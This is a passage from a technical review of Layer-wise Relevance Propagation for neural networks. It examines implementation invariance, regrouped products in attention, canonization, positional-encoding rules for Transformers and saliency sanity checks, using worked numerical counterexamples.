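Outside ReLU networks, the absorbing version can fail too. The sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(x/2)$, and both formulas give 0.88 at $x = 2$. The input receives all 0.88 in a network with a single sigmoid neuron, but only 0.38 in a network that uses tanh, where the constant ½ absorbs the other 0.5. Ancona and colleagues report that the epsilon rule failed to produce meaningful attributions on networks with sigmoids. They suspect the cause is the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$, which becomes extremely large near $z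 = 0$ when $\varphi(0)$ is not zero.

### Regrouping a product

Ancona and colleagues also exclude networks that multiply activations by one another, as Transformers do. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* constructs a pair of such networks to test AttnLRP, which splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. Both networks compute $y = x_1x_2x_3$, which is 24 at the input (2, 3, 4). The first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, then multiplies the result by $x_3$. AttnLRP gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the intermediate product, which it then splits into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. The second network multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, so $x_1$ gets 12 and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

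| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP on $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal split among three factors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The proof works for any inputs with a nonzero output, not only 2, 3 and 4. The factor that joins last always gets half of the output and the other two get a quarter each, so changing the grouping changes the scores. This discrepancy comes from the halving rule. The paper attributes such discrepancies to operations that are not associative, but multiplication is associative.

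AttnLRP's justification for the equal split suggests a repair, which is to apply the rule to all three factors at once. Achtibat and colleagues derived a share of $1/N$ for each of $N$ factors, which gives 8, 8 and 8 here. The attributions disagree only because the software applies the two-factor rule twice to a product of three factors.

An experiment with linear attention shows how much the grouping matters in a trained network. Linear attention omits the softmax, so the attention layer is a product of three matrices, which a program can compute as $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. The researchers trained such a model on MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Both versions used the same weights and reached about 85% accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between lists of pixel scores.

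| Method | Between the two versions | With leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

A short calculation explains why AttnLRP's scores changed only in part. With the stabiliser at zero and no softmax, AttnLRP amounts to gradient times input with a factor of ½ for every product on the way back. Let $q$, $k$ and $v$ be the gradient-times-input scores that a pixel gets through its query, key and value. The two groupings then give it

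$$\frac{v}{2} + \frac{q}{4} + \frac{k}{4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{q}{2} + \frac{k}{4} + \frac{v}{4}.$$

The scores differ by $(v - q)/4$, so a pixel keeps its score if its query and value matter equally. Regrouping cannot change the rest.

Integrated gradients passed the invariance test perfectly but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers first rescaled each list of scores to add up to one. Dividing by a negative total would reverse the sign of every score on an image, and so the sign of the correlation. But a method can clearly satisfy the axiom without being accurate, since a method that gives every input a score of zero satisfies it.

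Splitting relevance equally among the query, key and value would make AttnLRP independent of the grouping, but it might not bring the scores closer to leave-one-out. If the network has no constants, tripling the input multiplies the output by 27, and the equal split gives $(q + k + v)/3$, the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

### Standard attention

The paper's proof covers models with linear attention. In a standard Transformer, the softmax sits between $QK^\top$ and $V$, so a program cannot compute $K^\top V$ first. The paper acknowledges that this prevents a direct test and concludes only that standard attention may also violate the axiom.

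One regrouping remains possible in standard attention. After averaging the values, each head multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ of learned weights, and $(AV)W = A(VW)$. This does not change the AttnLRP scores. Call the layer's output $Y$, and write the relevance that arrives there as $Y \odot G$, where $\odot$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If the program computes $AV$ first, the epsilon rule gives $AV$ a relevance of $(AV) \odot (GW^\top)$, and the equal split passes half of it to the values. If the program computes $VW$ first, the equal split gives $VW$ a relevance of $\tfrac12 (VW) \odot (A^\top G)$, which the epsilon rule passes on to $V$. In both cases

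$$R(V) = \tfrac12\, V \odot (A^\top G\, W^\top), \qquad R(A) = \tfrac12\, A \odot (G\, W^\top V^\top).$$

This is because $W$ is fixed, so relevance still passes through only one product of two activations. The result holds only if the stabiliser is zero and no denominator is zero.

It also requires the epsilon rule in the linear layer. With attention weights of ¾ and ¼, values of (4, 1) and (8, 6), and a matrix $W$ that subtracts the second number from the first, the output is 2.75 whether the program computes $AV$ or $VW$ first. The epsilon rule gives the two values scores of 1.125 and 0.25 in either order. The gamma rule, taken to the limit where only contributions that support the output count, gives them 0.825 and 0.55 if the program computes $AV$ first, and 1.125 and 0.25 if it computes $VW$ first. Achtibat and colleagues got their best results on image Transformers with the gamma rule,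 so this example is closer to their practice than the product of three inputs is.

The paper's counterexample does not apply to CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants. On the linear-attention pair, CP-LRP passes all the relevance through the values and gives each pixel a score of $v$, whichever product is computed first. This holds only if the analyst treats the same factors as constants in both programs. In the bare product $x_1x_2x_3$, the analyst has to choose which factor is the value, and a different choice would assign all 24 units of relevance to a different input.

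### Leave-one-out and perturbation tests on BERT

In the paper's perturbation test on BERT, each LRP variant led on one of the two collections of film reviews. The table also includes two other methods and the correlation of each method's scores with leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time. The gap is the perturbation test result, and higher values are better in every column.

| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
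|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The two criteria give opposite rankings of the LRP variants on SST. According to the paper's introduction, CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on perturbation metrics, but this is true only on SST. Leave-one-out, the supposed reference, has a smaller gap than either variant on both datasets. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one token, while the perturbation test removes more and more of the text, in blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB. If a token's information appears elsewhere in the review, removing that token can have little effect on its own but a large effect once the other copies are gone.

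Apart from leave-one-out itself, only one method in the table is guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance, and it had almost no correlation with leave-one-out. A method must satisfy invariance to agree exactly with leave-one-out on every network, but on the networks people use, a method that violates invariance can still be much closer to leave-one-out than one that satisfies it.

The paper attributes AttnLRP's lower correlation on SST mainly to its softmax rule. But CP-LRP skips the softmax and also sends all the relevance to the values, while AttnLRP sends them half. Separating the two effects would take a third variant that sends half the relevance to the values and discards the rest.

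*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports mixed results from replacing AttnLRP with CP-LRP in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, using CP-LRP only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than using it in every layer did. On IMDB, using it only in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while using it in the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the best result, 0.30. The paper's conclusion that the softmax rule does most harm in the middle and late layers therefore fits SST better than IMDB.

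The limitations it lists include the small range of models, the single set of LRP rules, and the possibility that masking creates texts unlike those in the model's training data.

### Merging layers into a standard form

LRP researchers usually respond to the invariance problem with canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before computing the scores. They developed it for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations to make training easier. During training, the layer uses the mean and spread of the current batch of examples. After training, it uses a fixed mean $\mu$, spread $\sigma$, scale $s$ and shift $t$. If it follows a neuron with weights $w_i$ and constant $b$, the two steps together are

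$$\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b - \mu\Big) + t = \sum_i \frac{s\,w_i}{\sigma}\,x_i + \frac{s\,(b - \mu)}{\sigma} + t,$$

which is a single neuron with new weights and a new constant.

Merging can change the scores for the same reason that $f$ and $g$ get different ones. For example, if a normalisation layer subtracts 1 from $x_1$ before a neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$, the neuron's contributions at the input (3, 1) are 2 and −1. After merging, they are 3 and −1, and the neuron has a constant of −1. If the constant is left out of the denominator, merging changes the scores from (2, −1) to (1.5, −0.5). If the constant absorbs relevance, the scores are (3, −1) both before and after merging, so merging has no benefit for this version on ReLU networks.

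*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) compared merging with the earlier practice of skipping normalisation layers during the backward pass. The networks were tested on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, merging produced better heatmaps. For fully connected networks with batch normalisation, both methods produced heatmaps that highlighted the whole centre of the image, and Guillemot and colleagues called them unusable. They judged the results by eye and expected a good heatmap to mark the pixels that a person would pick. This tests plausibility and does not show whether merging improves fidelity.

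Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, extended canonization to more complicated image classifiers and measured its effects with several metrics. They found it generally beneficial on every architecture they tested, though the size of the effect depended on the aspect of quality measured. They also note that if normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the edges of the image, the merged constant varies with position, and a standard convolutional layer cannot represent it.

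One of their techniques can make the scores for the ReLU pair match. When a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next linear layer, they swap the ReLU and the normalisation by changing the ReLU's threshold. Applied to $g$, this replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ with $\max(x_1, 1) - 1$, and the −1 can then be moved into the output neuron. If the constant is left out of the denominator, the scores for $g$ at (3, 1) become 1.5 and −0.5, the same as for $f$.

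But canonization removes only the differences that its designers anticipated. For a network that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, again at (3, 1), an LRP rule that counts only positive contributions gives scores of 3 and 1. Adding two more copies of the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, leaves the function unchanged because the copies cancel. However, the positive contributions are now 6 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so the scores become about 3.43 and 0.57. With outgoing weights of 1,000 and −1,000, $x_1$ receives nearly all of the total score. The same construction works on any network, and merging normalisation layers does not undo it. The epsilon rule still gives 3 and 1 with the added neurons.

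*Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP to decide which parts of a network to delete and applies this positive-only rule in every layer. It acknowledges that LRP is not implementation invariant and that canonization might be necessary for the best results.

Transformers present a further difficulty because their LayerNorm computes a new mean and spread for every input, so it can't be merged into fixed weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests treating larger attention blocks as single units but does not develop a rule for them.

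### One rule for each operation

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines LRP for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers, so that developers do not have to write new code for each architecture. Its system, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that machine-learning software keeps for computing gradients. That record often omits values that LRP needs. The gradient of a sum, for instance, does not depend on the numbers added, so the software does not store them. When DynamicLRP reaches such a step, it creates a placeholder called a promise, continues until it finds stored values it can use to reconstruct the missing ones, and then completes the postponed calculation.

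DynamicLRP's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for text, images and sound. On an image Transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a perturbation test, but DynamicLRP ran faster and used more memory. On VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, a widely used LRP package, scored 1.69.

With this design, the scores no longer depend on how a programmer groups operations into layers, but they can still depend on which operations the program performs and in what order. As before, two successive multiplications with equal splitting give scores of 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6, depending on which multiplication is done first.

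Lee and Millan Arias suggest a rule for addition that shares relevance in proportion to absolute values. Under this rule, even the attributions for a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. An example is the sum of 3, −2 and 1, which is 2.

| Order of addition | Score of 3 | Score of −2 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3 - 2) + 1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| $3 + (-2 + 1)$ | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
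| Epsilon rule, either order | 3 | −2 | 1 |

Moving only the brackets changes the first number's rank from second to first. The absolute values cause this problem, and an operation-level system that used signed contributions for addition would avoid it.

### Whether explanations should ignore structure

The remaining reply is to reject the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that attribution is defined as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, with no mention of how the network computes that output. Pahde and colleagues agree that invariance is desirable from a functional perspective, but they describe LRP as passing messages through the network, so its scores depend on structure by design.

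Some uses of LRP require scores that depend on how a network computes its function. Deleting unneeded neurons, as in *Pruning by Explaining*, requires scoring the neurons themselves, and two networks that compute the same function can have different neurons to delete. But the axiom is about input scores, and the pruning example does not settle how those should behave. Someone who claims that $x_3$ should get 12 units in one network and 6 in the other still has to explain what differs between the two cases.

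One possible answer for the product is that, if the network combines $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, they count as a unit and share half of the credit, while $x_3$ gets the other half. The scores then describe the order of the calculation. That could interest a researcher who studies a circuit inside a network, but engineers often choose the order for speed. In the MNIST experiment, with 196 pixels and 32 numbers for each, computing $(QK^\top)V$ takes about 2.46 million multiplications, while $Q(K^\top V)$ takes about 0.40 million. An engineer who switched to the faster order would change the explanation of every prediction, even though the predictions stayed the same. A clinician or loan applicant reading those explanations would have no reason to care about the switch.

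Recent work continues to treat invariance as a standard requirement. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts integrated gradients to inputs that influence one another, proves the axiom on the condition that the assumed causal links between inputs stay fixed. It argues that this condition does not weaken the axiom, because the axiom compares two models under the same explanation setup. The same argument would not justify defending LRP by counting the network's structure as part of the setup, because the structure belongs to the model being explained, whereas the causal links describe the data. If the structure counted as setup, two networks with different structures would never be comparable, and every method would satisfy the axiom automatically.

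A more defensible claim specifies which changes to a network should leave the scores unchanged. With a negligible stabiliser, the LRP rules discussed here give the same scores after either of the changes described by Grigsby and colleagues, reordering neurons and rescaling their weights, because each contribution keeps its share of the neuron's sum. The ReLU pair and the regrouped product do not refute a claim of invariance under only these changes. Whether that claim is enough depends on whether anyone will merge, regroup or optimise the network between training it and explaining it.

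## Judging a proof built on zero weights: positional encoding in LRP

Attention alone is insensitive to word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens in a text doesn't change which keys a query matches or which values it averages. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, a component that represents each token's place in the sequence. *Revisiting LRP*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that earlier versions of LRP for Transformers all ignore this component. Its most serious criticism is Lemma 3.3, which states that current LRP rules have low fidelity, especially when position matters. The proof consists of one example, a two-token attention head whose query, key and value weights are all zero.

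Models encode position in different ways. The simplest is to add a vector for the position to the vector for the token before the first layer. Llama models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the logit between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. The lemma uses a third design, ALiBi, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, developed so that a model could handle longer texts than it saw in training. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each logit in proportion to distance. For a query at position $i$ and an earlier key at position $j$, the logit becomes

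$$q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i - j),$$

where the slope $m$ is a fixed number that differs from head to head.

### The proof as written

The June 2025 preprint of *Revisiting LRP* gives the proof in an appendix. (The abstract in the conference proceedings makes the same claims as the preprint's, with small changes of wording.) The model is a single causal head, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Its inputs are two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and

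$$Q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad K_i = W_K x_i, \qquad V_i = W_V x_i + b, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{Q_i K_j}{\sqrt d} + (i - j).$$

The example is meant to represent a task that depends only on position. To stop the tokens' content from affecting the prediction, the proof sets $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to zero and leaves $b$ nonzero. Only the distances remain in the logits, and both values equal $b$. The proof then multiplies the logits directly by the values:

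$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O_1 = 0, \qquad O_2 = 1 \times b + 0 \times b = b.$$

AttnLRP passes half of the relevance of $O_2$ back to the value $V_1$ and half to $A_{21}$. The token contributes $0 \times x_1$ to $V_1$, so the constant absorbs all of that half. The other half reaches a sum of two terms, 0 from the query and key and 1 from the distance. Current rules treat the distance as a constant, and the zero weights in the query and key stop any relevance from reaching the tokens. CP-LRP sends all the relevance through $V_1$, where the constant absorbs it. Both tokens score zero under either method. The paper calls this explanation unfaithful because it indicates the same impact for every token.

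The calculation is correct for this model, but the model is not ALiBi. Press and colleagues subtract the distance, while the lemma adds it, so its head favours distant tokens. The lemma's slope of 1 is also steeper than any they used, which ran from ½ down to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. Neither change affects the all-zero map, and the missing softmax matters much more.

### Restoring the softmax

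With the softmax in place, the logits of 1 and 0 become attention weights of 0.731 and 0.269. The output is

$$O_2 = 0.731\,b + 0.269\,b = b.$$

The attention weights always add up to 1 and both values are $b$, so the head outputs $b$ whatever the tokens contain and wherever they are. Hiding token 1 from the head moves all the attention to token 2 and leaves the output at $b$. Swapping the tokens or changing the slope doesn't change the output either. A score of zero is therefore correct for each token and for position.

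The paper's own method also returns zero here. It builds on AttnLRP, whose softmax rule assigns relevance to a logit only if the relevance of its attention weight differs from that weight's proportional share. The two attention weights receive $0.731\,b/2$ and $0.269\,b/2$, which are their proportional shares, so the logits receive no relevance and the position-aware rules have none to pass on to the positions. On a real attention head with these weights, the example would not distinguish the new rules from the old ones.

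Without the softmax, the head's output depends on position: it is 0 in the first slot and $b$ in the second, and would be $2b + b = 3b$ in a third. With the softmax, the output is $b$ in every slot. So the example works as a positional task only without the softmax, which standard Transformers use. One could defend it as a claim about attention without softmax, but the lemma is about Transformers with attention-level positional encoding in general, and its proof contains no mention of removing the softmax.

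### Content and position as inputs

Suppose we accept the model without softmax. Whether LRP fails on it still depends on the criterion, and the proof does not name one. Editing the content of either token, say from 2 to 7, leaves $O_2$ at $b$. Hiding token 1 from the head lowers $O_2$ from $b$ to 0, while hiding token 2 changes nothing, because its logit is already zero. (The query stays in place in both cases.)

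| Measurement on the model without softmax | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the content is set to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when the head cannot see the token | $b$ | 0 |
| AttnLRP and CP-LRP | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance of each token's position under the new ALiBi rule | $b/2$ | $b$ |

If the inputs are the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the model is a constant function and the zero attributions are correct. Gradient times input and integrated gradients return the same zeros, so the example would count against them as much as against LRP. If the inputs also include the positions, the output $(i - j)\,b$ depends on them, and a method that scores only content omits everything the output depends on. The example supports the paper's main proposal, to redefine the inputs as pairs of tokens and positions, but it is no evidence that LRP distributes relevance badly among the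 inputs it was given.

The last row of the table comes from the ALiBi rule in the paper's appendix, which first gives the distance its share of the logit's relevance and then divides that share between the two positions:

$$R(i) = \frac{i}{i - j}\,R(P_{ij}), \qquad R(j) = \frac{j}{i - j}\,R(P_{ij}).$$

The relevance of the distance term, $R(P_{ij})$, is $b/2$. With $i = 2$ and $j = 1$, the positions get $b$ and $b/2$. This ranks token 2 above token 1, the reverse of the ranking found by hiding the tokens. The scores also add up to three times the relevance that entered the step. The total is wrong because of a sign error. Position $j$ enters the distance as $-j$, so the epsilon rule should give it $-b/2$. The corrected scores add up to $b/2$, as they should, but token 2 still ranks first.

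A further problem remains after the correction. ALiBi depends only on the distance between tokens, so moving both tokens 100 places along a longer text leaves their logit unchanged. Yet at positions 102 and 101, the corrected rule gives them $51b$ and $-50.5b$. These faults don't affect the paper's experiments, which use models with rotary encoding or learned position vectors. But they mean that the new method fails on the example the paper uses to show its advantage.

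### How much depends on the exact zeros

A weight of exactly zero can produce a score that no network with similar weights would give, so this example uses a slightly positive value weight. Let $W_V = 0.001$, $b = 1$ and $x_1 = 1$, again without softmax. The value of token 1 and the output are then both 1.001, and CP-LRP passes all 1.001 to the value.

| Bias convention | Score of token 1 when $W_V = 0$ | Score of token 1 when $W_V = 0.001$ |
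|---|---|---|
| Constant absorbs relevance | 0 | 0.001 |
| Constant left out of the denominator | 0 | about 1 |
| Constant's share split equally | 1 | 1.001 |

The proof describes the epsilon rule as one that "ignores the bias term completely" and shares relevance according to the weights. Taken literally, this description matches the middle row, where the zero depends on the stabiliser and disappears almost as soon as the weight moves away from zero. The lemma is stronger under the convention that AttnLRP actually uses, in which the constant absorbs relevance. A small weight then gives a small score, so the map is near zero for a whole region of networks.

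Equal splitting, by contrast, gives token 1 the full output and token 2 nothing, even when token 1's weight is exactly zero. Hiding the tokens produces the same values. Achtibat and colleagues have good reasons to avoid equal splitting in deep networks, but a lemma about "current LRP attribution rules" has to specify which rules it covers.

### A milder two-token head

A fairer example keeps the softmax and lets the tokens carry different values. Take a head whose value weight is 1 with no constant, so that the values are the tokens themselves, 2 and 1. The query and key weights stay at zero, and position alone sets the logits to 1 and 0. The attention weights are again 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is

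$$0.731 \times 2 + 0.269 \times 1 = 1.731.$$

A gap of 1 between two logits is ordinary. In the models of Press and colleagues, a slope of ½ produces this gap between keys two places apart, and a slope of 1/256 produces it between keys 256 places apart. If the logits were equal, the output would be the plain average, 1.5, so the positional bias raises it by 0.231.

AttnLRP passes half of each token's contribution to its value, which gives scores of 0.731 and 0.134. The attention weights receive the same two amounts. The softmax rule then gives the logit of token 1

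$$1 \times \big(0.731 - 0.731 \times 0.866\big) = 0.098,$$

where 0.866 is the total relevance of the attention weights. The other logit is zero and gets nothing. Since position supplies the whole logit, a position-aware rule would assign the 0.098 to position. Existing rules let it disappear.

| Destination of the relevance under AttnLRP | Amount |
|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.731 |
| Token 2 | 0.134 |
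| Position | 0.098 |
| Constant term of the softmax | 0.767 |
| Total | 1.731 |

The map is no longer all zeros, but the tokens still receive only half of the output. Most of the missing half is unrelated to position: scoring the positional term would recover 0.098, about 6% of the output, while the softmax constant would still absorb 44%. CP-LRP also ignores position, but it gives the tokens 1.462 and 0.269, which add up to the full output. So a method can leave out position without breaking conservation in an attention head.

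The scores can be compared with each token's effect on the output, measured as the original output minus the output with that token hidden. Hiding token 1 lowers the output from 1.731 to 1, an effect of 0.731. Hiding token 2 raises it to 2, an effect of −0.269. AttnLRP's score for token 1 matches its effect, but only because token 1's value is twice token 2's. With values of 3 and 1, the effect would be 1.462 and the score 1.097. For token 2, both versions of LRP give a score with the wrong sign.

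Reversing the sign of the positional term, so that it penalises distance as ALiBi does, makes the disagreement worse. The logits become −1 and 0, and the output falls to 1.269.

| Distance penalised | Token 1 | Token 2 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with position scored | 0.269 | 0.366 | −0.098 |
| CP-LRP | 0.538 | 0.731 | 0 |
| Change when the token is hidden or the logits are made equal | 0.269 | −0.731 | −0.231 |

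Both versions now rank token 2 first, although hiding it would raise the output. No denominator here is close to zero, so the wrong ranking holds under small changes to the weights, including small nonzero query and key weights. This counterexample is more robust than the lemma's, but it shows a different fault. LRP does not account for attention moving to another token when one is hidden. Scoring position does not fix this. Adding the −0.098 to token 1, whose logit it came from, lowers that token to 0.171 and puts it further behind.

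A defender of LRP can instead define removing a token as setting its value to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed. The changes in output are then exactly the CP-LRP scores.

### The conservation lemmas

The other two lemmas in *Revisiting LRP* concern conservation. Lemma 3.1 covers models that add position vectors at the input. If a token's input to the first layer is $Z = E + P$, with $E$ for content and $P$ for position, the epsilon rule divides the relevance of $Z$ between them. Keeping only the share of $E$ leaves a total of

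$$\sum R_E = \sum R_Z - \sum R_P,$$

so conservation fails whenever the positional relevance does not sum to zero. The paper omits that condition, but the argument is otherwise sound and doesn't depend on special weights.

To check whether the condition holds in practice, the paper measured positional relevance in three sizes of DeiT, an image Transformer. Position accounted for 16.75% of total relevance in Tiny, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base. These figures support the claim that the discarded share is often too large to ignore. They don't show that the share is accurate, because the epsilon rule would produce a percentage like these whether or not it described the model well.

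A simpler remedy for these models is to stop the backward pass at $Z$. The content and position vectors belong to the same slot, so this keeps all the relevance and still gives one score per token. Suppose the content contributes 3 and the position −1, and their sum of 2 has a relevance of 2. Stopping at the sum gives the token 2, while splitting gives 3 and −1, which also add up to 2. Splitting is useful for seeing the two parts separately, but it cannot change the token's total.

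The paper's final scores differ from this total because its last step adds up only the positive parts. The token above would get 3, which is more than the relevance available to distribute, so this step breaks the conservation property that the lemmas are used to defend.

According to Lemma 3.2, the new rules conserve relevance in models with attention-level encoding. The proof assumes that the standard rules conserve relevance by assigning the full output to the content, and concludes that the new rules assign the full output to content and position together. If "content" means the same quantity in the assumption and the conclusion, the positional total has to be zero. The sensible reading is that some of the relevance the content would otherwise have received goes to position instead.

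Even then, the lemma holds only if every other step conserves relevance. The proof considers only operations that combine two or more matrices, so it skips the softmax. In the two-token head above, the tokens and position together receive 0.964 of the 1.731 units, and the rest goes to the softmax constant. The lemma therefore holds for AttnLRP only if relevance assigned to such constants counts as conserved. The lemma is also no reason to prefer the new rules on Llama models, because rotating a query by a fixed matrix is a linear step, where the ordinary epsilon rule already conserves relevance.

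### How the rotary rule divides relevance

The rule for rotary encoding treats the rotation matrix as a factor in a product. If a rotated query has 2 units of relevance, the rule gives 1 to the original query and 1 to the rotation. It does the same for keys, then adds the two positional shares and stores each layer's sum separately in what the paper calls a sink. The final score of a token combines its content relevance with its positional relevance from every layer.

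The equal split follows AttnLRP's rule for products, which compares each factor with zero. Zero is an odd baseline for a rotation because replacing the rotation matrix with zeros would erase the query, whereas removing position should leave the query unrotated. Even at an angle of zero, where the matrix changes nothing, the rule gives the matrix half of the query's relevance.

A "position only" map uses only the sinks. Queries and keys depend on the tokens' content, but the rule relabels half of their relevance as positional regardless of the rotation. A good result for such a map could therefore mean that position matters, or that the relevance of queries and keys identifies useful tokens.

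The rule also needs relevance to reach the queries and keys. CP-LRP propagates none to them, so the position-aware rules for attention can extend AttnLRP but not CP-LRP.

### Tests on trained models

The experiments provide better evidence than the lemmas that the new scores are useful on real models. The main-text tests in *Revisiting LRP* used three versions of Llama trained to classify IMDB film reviews. A generation test restored tokens to an empty text in order of their scores, and a pruning test removed them. The activation area measures how strongly the model supports its prediction during a test, and the error area measures how far its output differs from the original. The table shows the results for LLaMa 2-7b, including a version of the method without the positive-only sums across separate sinks.

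| Scores | Generation: activation (higher is better) | Generation: error (lower is better) | Pruning: activation (higher is better) | Pruning: error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |
| Position only | 0.771 | 6.792 | 0.771 | 6.823 |
| Full method | **0.796** | **6.521** | **0.790** | **6.325** |
| Full method without separate sinks | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |

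The full method beat AttnLRP on all four measures. But without the separate sinks, it did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four, even though it still assigned relevance to position. So the improvement depends heavily on how the method collects and filters relevance. Applying the same positive-only sum to AttnLRP's content scores would help show how much of the gain comes from position.

The paper overstates its result on Tiny-LLaMa, a smaller model. It reports that the method reduced the generation error by 51.41%, but that reduction, from 8.065 to 3.918, came from using the position-only scores. The full method reduced the error to 4.915, or by 39%. The paper also says the full method had the best result on every measure, but its error in the pruning test was slightly higher than AttnLRP's, at 4.082 against 4.030.

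The gains were smaller on LLaMA 3-8B without extra training. On multiple-choice questions, the generation error fell from 66.4 with AttnLRP to 61.3 with the full method and 61.0 with position alone. On next-token prediction for Wikipedia articles, it fell from 41.7 to 40.5. The paper suggests that changes in the scores matter less here because these texts are long.

The image results are less consistent. The perturbation tests in the table masked from 10% to 90% of an image's patches and measured the model's accuracy. With a good method, accuracy stays high when the lowest-scoring patches are masked first and falls quickly when the highest-scoring patches are masked first.

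| DeiT version | Lowest first: AttnLRP | Lowest first: full method | Highest first: AttnLRP | Highest first: full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 52.2 | **55.0** | 10.8 | **9.9** |
| Small | 50.7 | **53.5** | 10.5 | **9.1** |
| Tiny | 43.8 | **50.1** | **2.8** | 3.6 |

These numbers are for explanations of the class that the model predicted. For explanations of the correct class, AttnLRP did better in the highest-first test on Base as well as Tiny. The new method is consistently better at finding the patches that matter least to the model, but not at finding those that matter most, possibly because its maps cover more of each object while AttnLRP's concentrate on a few patches. A larger share of positional relevance also did not always mean a larger gain. Small had the largest share, but Tiny gained most in the lowest-first test.

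A segmentation test compared the maps with outlines of the objects in the images. Positional maps raised pixel accuracy from 72.2% to 72.7% on Base, from 72.1% to 73.1% on Small and from 74.8% to 76.6% on Tiny. These gains support the paper's observation that positional maps follow whole objects more closely. They are weaker evidence of fidelity, since a classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. The paper itself predicts that position will matter for boats on water and aeroplanes in the sky, and an accurate map of such a classifier could score lower because it includes the background.

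Testing the claim in Lemma 3.3 requires changing a token's position while keeping its content, and none of these tests does that. A researcher could swap the position numbers of two tokens in a trained model, leave everything else alone, and check whether the positional scores predict how much the output changes.

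## Judging results from random weights and very deep networks

Besides zero weights, researchers have used other extreme settings to argue against LRP, including networks with random weights and networks with very many layers. In both cases, they conclude that certain scores barely depend on what the network has learned, but the evidence from random weights is much easier to misread.

### The randomisation test

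*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct scores. A saliency map is a set of attribution scores drawn as an image. The tester computes a map for a trained network, replaces the learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method responds too little to what the model learned, so it cannot help debug the model. The main version randomises the output layer first and works down towards the input, comparing maps at each step. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels until it memorises them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

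The plain gradient passed the test on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photos, and on smaller networks. So did Grad-CAM, which highlights regions by weighting the outputs of a late layer with their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later confirmed a bug in the original code that kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised, but guided backpropagation also failed when they ran the test themselves.

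The results for gradient times input are the most relevant to LRP, because LRP's epsilon rule gives the same scores on ReLU networks when the constant absorbs relevance. On Inception v3, the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomisation fell to zero almost immediately. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

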